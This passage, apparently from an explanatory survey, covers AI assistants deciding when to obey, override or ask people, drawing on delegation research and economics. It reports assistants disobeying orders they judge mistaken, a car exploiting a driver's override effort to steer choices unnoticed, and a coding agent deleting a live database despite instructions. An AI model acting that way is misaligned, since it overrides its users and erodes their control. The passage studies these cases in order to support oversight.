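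The museum lover from earlier values a museum at 2 and a park at 0, and with β = 1 chooses the museum 88% of the time. An obedient assistant gives this traveller an average value of 1.76 per trip. An assistant that has learned the traveller's taste from many orders always books the museum, which gives a value of 2 per trip but means disobeying the 12% of orders that are for the park. Milli and colleagues prove that when each decision is separate, an ideal inferring robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person never errs. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn the person's goal.

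The proof assumes that the robot's list of possible goals contains the right one. Milli and colleagues describe each action by a set of features, and the person's goal as a set of weights on those features. Their simulations used ten actions and normally ten features. A robot that was missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

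Suppose an assistant describes hotels only by price and distance. One costs 100 and is 1 km away, another costs 150 and is 2 km away, and a third costs 200 and is 3 km away. If the assistant scores hotels by adding up weighted features, no set of weights makes the middle hotel better than both others. When a traveller asks for it, perhaps because it has a garden, the request seems to the assistant to be a mistake, so it books a different hotel. A tacit goal is particularly likely to be missing from the assistant's list of features because nobody has put it into words.

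Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model of a person's goals is missing a feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders and works out what it would have done if each had been its only evidence. If it estimates the goals by maximum likelihood, it should nearly always agree with a single order, because almost any order makes sense under some goal. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing a feature and it should keep obeying. In simulations with missing features, this robot did better than one that always trusted its inferences, and it did just as well when no features were missing.

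With the same method of estimation, the robot also acts the same way even if it misjudges how reliably the person chooses, unlike with the method that is best when the model is right. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. This seems right for tacit goals, because the argument for disobedience depends on the robot's list of what the person cares about, which is likely to be incomplete.

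### When overriding takes effort

People don't override every decision they disagree with, because taking over takes effort. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) models this as the *helper-AI problem*. The person and the assistant have the same reward function, but the person misjudges how the world works. The assistant has accurate models of both the world and the person's beliefs. The person can override the assistant's actions, but incurs a penalty for doing so.

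One of their simulations involves a driver who overestimates the risk of accidents in fast lanes. The numbers below are an illustration:

| Lane | True value | Value the driver expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 |
| Middle | 8 | 6 |
| Slow | 6 | 7 |

Suppose overriding takes effort worth 2, and the driver overrides only if they expect to gain more than that. If the car picks the fast lane, the driver expects to gain 3 by moving to the slow lane and does so, for a result of 6 − 2 = 4. If the car picks the middle lane, the driver expects to gain only 1 by moving and lets it continue, for a result of 8. The car should therefore choose the middle lane. A car that assumed the driver agreed with it would choose the fast lane and end up with 4, which is worse than the 6 it would get by driving in the slow lane from the start.

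Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same pattern in their highway simulation and in another where the pair gathered food and maintained a shelter. An assistant that planned for overrides did much better than one that assumed the person shared its beliefs. When overriding carried little penalty, the assistant that assumed shared beliefs did worse than the mistaken person would have done alone. An earlier preprint, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (2017), reports that the assistant's model of the person's beliefs can be useful even if it is inaccurate.

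Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, extend the idea to an assistant that has to learn the person's limitations and the cost of overriding. In Dimitrakakis and colleagues' model, the person knows the assistant's whole plan. Here they see only its next action, and they override it if

value of their own best action − value of the assistant's action > cost of overriding

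The person calculates both values from their own beliefs and expects the assistant to agree with them from the next step on.

In one simulation, a person asks a car to take them to a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The person discounts a reward t steps away by dividing it by 1 + γt, where γ measures impatience. This can reverse their preference as the shop gets closer. With γ = 1, a vegan meal worth 10 and five steps away counts as 1.67, and a doughnut worth 6 and three steps away counts as 1.50. Two steps later, the meal counts as 2.50 and the doughnut as 3.00, so the person takes over and stops for the doughnut.

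The route the car could take with an impatient person depended on the penalty for overriding. Below about 0.2, the person overrode the car whenever they disagreed and always ended up at the doughnut shop. Above 0.4, the car could take the direct route. In between, the person rejected the direct route but accepted a detour that avoided the shop and took two extra steps. The car learned this by trying the direct route and being overridden.

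In the food and shelter task, the assistant worked out the person's mistaken beliefs within about the first 10 of 100 steps. When Çelikok and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the person was right about the world and the assistant was wrong, the assistant learned from the overrides to do almost as well as the person. The people were simulated and followed the override rule exactly.

### If the disagreement is about the goal

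In both sets of experiments, the assistant already knows what counts as a good result. Çelikok and colleagues' general model allows the person and the assistant to have different reward functions, but their experiments don't test this. When the goal is tacit, the same method can work against the person.

Suppose the driver in the example understands the risks but finds fast driving unpleasant, which the car's reward function leaves out. The driver's own values for the lanes are then correct, and the slow lane is best, with a value of 7. The car still picks the middle lane, worth 6, and the driver still doesn't object, because objecting would take more effort than it would gain. The car can make the driver worse off by up to 2 at every such decision without being overridden. If it learns how much effort overriding takes, it can get closer to that limit.

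An assistant that treats silence as approval also misses the evidence that would correct it. It will conclude that the driver likes the middle lane, even though under the model silence means only that the driver doesn't dislike that lane enough to take over.

How easy overriding should be also depends on whether the goal is known. Assuming a known goal, Dimitrakakis and colleagues found that results generally improved as overriding took more effort, because the mistaken person interfered less. Applying this finding to a tacit goal would make it harder for the person to object when objections are most informative. If the goal is uncertain, overriding should take as little effort as possible, and the assistant should sometimes ask about choices that the person did not override.

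The doughnut example is ambiguous too. The person had asked for a vegan restaurant, so the car has some reason to treat the doughnut as a lapse. But someone who had changed their mind would override the car in the same way.

### Handing a decision back

An assistant may also need to start the handover itself. Çelikok and colleagues let the designer set the reward or penalty the assistant receives when the person overrides it. A penalty makes sense for a car that shouldn't force its owner to take the wheel. In an aircraft, the designer might instead reward the assistant for safely prompting an override when the operator's attention is drifting.

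A person who has not been following the task may decide badly when they suddenly get control. In the off-switch example, suppose a person who has been paying attention errs 10% of the time and one who has just been interrupted errs 50%. Handing over to the attentive person is worth 5, but handing over to the interrupted one is worth only 1, which is less than the 2 from the assistant acting on its own. If a short briefing lowers the interrupted person's error rate to 10% but reduces the value by 1, handing over after the briefing is worth 4. So an assistant that expects to need the person should tell them before the decision is due.

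Even an attentive person may disagree with the assistant because they trust the evidence less. Çelikok and colleagues give the example of a rover that has to collect good rocks. The assistant knows that the sensor works well from a distance, but the person thinks it is unreliable and wants to drive up to every rock. If a distant reading shows that a rock is good, the person may still refuse to let the rover pick it up. The assistant could repeat the measurement until the person is convinced, but this could take longer than visiting all the rocks. Çelikok and colleagues call this the *belief alignment problem*. The disagreement is about facts rather than goals, and a person who could see the sensor's past accuracy might need less convincing.

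### Asking permission before acting

An override comes too late if the assistant has already violated a tacit constraint. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) proposes that an assistant should change only what it has permission to change. The assistant divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must leave alone and those it isn't sure about. It leaves the uncertain ones alone until the person says it may change them.

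In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet and makes it dirty. The robot could instead open a door and either move one of two boxes or go all the way round them. It doesn't know whether the carpet, the door or the boxes matter to the person.

Asking about everything would be tedious, so the robot looks for the questions that could affect its plan:

1. It finds the best plan as if it could change every unknown feature, and notes what that plan changes. Here this is the carpet.
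2. It forbids those changes and finds the best remaining plan, which opens the door and moves a box.
3. It repeats this with different combinations of forbidden changes until no new features appear.

The room also contains a third box and another door, but the robot never asks about them because no best plan changes them. In this example, the robot could skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features because it had already found the best plan for them.

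If the robot can ask only once, about a limited number of features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*. This is the most it could lose, under any set of permissions, compared with asking the best question of the same size. Suppose it can ask about two features, and the plans have these values:

| Plan | Permission needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
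| Move the first box | Door and first box | 8 |
| Move the second box | Door and second box | 7 |
| Walk round the boxes | Door | 5 |
| Leave the switch on | None | 0 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door. In the worst case, the person would allow the door and the first box but not the carpet. The robot would then walk round the boxes for a value of 5, when asking about the door and the first box would have led to 8, so the maximum regret is 3. If it asked about the door and the first box, it could miss permission to cross the carpet and lose 10. Unlike the value of information, maximum regret can be calculated without a probability for each answer.

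If the person answers correctly, the robot never makes a forbidden change to a feature on its list. This guarantee requires that the robot know exactly how its actions affect the world and that the list include everything the person cares about. The method also assumes that permission for one feature is independent of the others, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real permissions can be conditional. For example, a person may not mind an open inside door as long as the outside door is shut.

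The method requires the robot to know at least one safe plan in advance, even a poor one. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the case where the robot knows of none. The robot then tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

Asking permission works fairly well when constraints are tacit, because "May I leave this door open?" is easier to answer than "What should I avoid?" But the person still has to foresee the consequences, and an owner who forgets that the cat could escape will say yes. The robot could reduce this risk by also describing the likely result, for example that the door would be open for an hour.

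### When a mistake cannot be undone

A robot in an unfamiliar place may not have a complete list of features or know what its actions will do. Most learning methods rely on trial and error, which is unacceptable if one mistake could be irreparable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor for help instead.

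In each round, the agent's action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe over T rounds is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks add up quickly. An agent that is safe with probability 0.999 in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe. At 0.9999, the chance is 90%. So a low but constant rate of mistakes, which many learning methods allow, is not safe over many rounds.

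Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an agent either asks a mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then assume that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting where mistakes are recoverable. Under this assumption, they give a method which guarantees that, as the number of rounds grows, the gap between the agent's performance and the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help.

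The second guarantee concerns the rate of requests, not their total. An agent that asked 10 times in its first 100 rounds and 100 times in its first 10,000 would have cut its rate from 10% to 1%, but the mentor would have answered ten times as many questions.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent relies on what it has learned if the situation is close to one it has already asked about. Otherwise it asks a mentor, who says what they would do. The agent never sees a reward, so its only feedback is the mentor's answers. The paper's objective can represent total irreversible damage as well as the chance of a single disaster.

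This suits tacit goals better than asking for rules does, because the mentor only has to know what to do, not explain why. But the agent aims to do nearly as well as the mentor, so it will copy the mentor's mistakes. It also needs a good measure of which situations are alike. An agent that doesn't notice the cat may treat two different rooms as the same and fail to ask when it should.

### How information and bias affect delegation

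Economists have long studied how much freedom to give someone who knows more but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström's work on delegation suggests letting them decide within limits. Here the person limits the assistant's choices, which is the reverse of a restricted option set.

Suppose the ideal length of a museum visit could be anywhere from 0 to 100 minutes, with every length equally likely. The assistant knows the ideal length, but always prefers a longer visit. The person doesn't know and would choose 50 minutes. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in minutes:

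| Assistant's bias | Person decides | Assistant decides freely | Assistant decides up to the best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.9 | 0 | 0 (no limit needed) |
| 20 | 28.9 | 20.0 | 17.1 (limit of 80) |
| 30 | 28.9 | 30.0 | 23.2 (limit of 70) |
| 50 | 28.9 | 50.0 | 28.9 (limit of 50) |

The person has reason to give the assistant more freedom when it is better informed and less when it is more biased. If the assistant's bias is 30 minutes, letting it choose freely is worse than letting the person decide, but a limit of 70 minutes makes delegation worthwhile. The less the person knows, the more bias they can accept. If they already knew the ideal length to within a 40-minute range, a bias of 20 minutes would make delegation useless.

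An assistant that has left something out of the goal is also biased in this sense, even if it isn't selfish, because its errors will run in a consistent direction. To set the right limit, the person has to know which way the assistant errs and roughly by how much. When the goal is tacit, they may learn this only from experience, which is a reason to start with tight limits and relax them later.

In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A manager who has no time to study a proposal tends to approve it, so real authority passes to the subordinate who wrote it. The same can happen with an off switch. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the person perfectly judges the proposals they read, but reads only one in five and approves the rest. The arrangement is then worth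 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, which is not much better than letting the assistant act. The person has formal authority over every decision but real authority over only a fifth of them. It would be better for the assistant to ask less often, about the decisions where it is least sure.

### Deciding what the instructions leave out

Instructions, like contracts, have gaps. Economists call the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open *residual control rights*. In the theory of Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, the owner of an asset holds these rights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, has no interests of its own that inherently conflict with the person's.

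Zhang and colleagues' rule gives all residual control to the person, because the robot may not change anything without permission. Milli and colleagues' inferring robot takes much of that control for itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work on incomplete contracts and AI emphasises something in between. Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply *implied terms*. An employee told to carry boxes across a room as fast as possible will walk round a vase in the way, although nobody mentioned vases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need to be able to fill gaps in the same way.

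Implied terms mean the adviser can ask fewer questions, but they reflect what people in general want. They are therefore most useful for common constraints, such as protecting the vase. An unusual one, such as a traveller's wish to see the tower at sunset, still depends on permission or override.

An assistant can also ignore stated terms. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database after he had told it to make no changes. Replit responded in part by separating test databases from live ones, which limits what an agent can do even when it misreads or disregards an instruction. A single report doesn't show how common such failures are, but it is a good reason not to rely on permission alone when an action is hard to reverse.

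### How much control people want to keep

These models use error rates, costs and information to determine who should decide, but people also have preferences about control. For *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), Lubars and Tan surveyed people online about 100 tasks, from everyday chores to medical diagnosis. Each participant considered one task and chose whether to do it without AI, lead with the AI's help, let the AI lead with human help, or automate it fully.

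People in Lubars and Tan's study most often chose to lead, with the AI helping. The average response did not favour full automation for any of the 100 tasks. Trust in the AI was the factor most closely related to how much people would delegate. The need to understand the AI's reasons, which Lubars and Tan counted as part of trust, was not strongly related to how much people would delegate.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it asked about imagined assistants several years before capable AI agents were widely available. Its finding that participants disagreed about the same task may stay relevant for longer. Their agreement was only 0.06 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) when they imagined doing the task themselves and 0.17 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. Some of this disagreement is noise, because each task had about five responses in each version, but the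 result suggests that no single level of autonomy will suit everyone, even for one task.

Preferences about control can also be tacit. Someone who says they want to approve every booking may get tired of it after a day, and someone who asks for full automation may object the first time the assistant cancels a dinner. An assistant could therefore treat the chosen level of autonomy as a starting point and propose a change when the person keeps approving one kind of decision without edits or keeps reversing another. It should ask before taking more control, since repeated approval may only mean the person has stopped reading.
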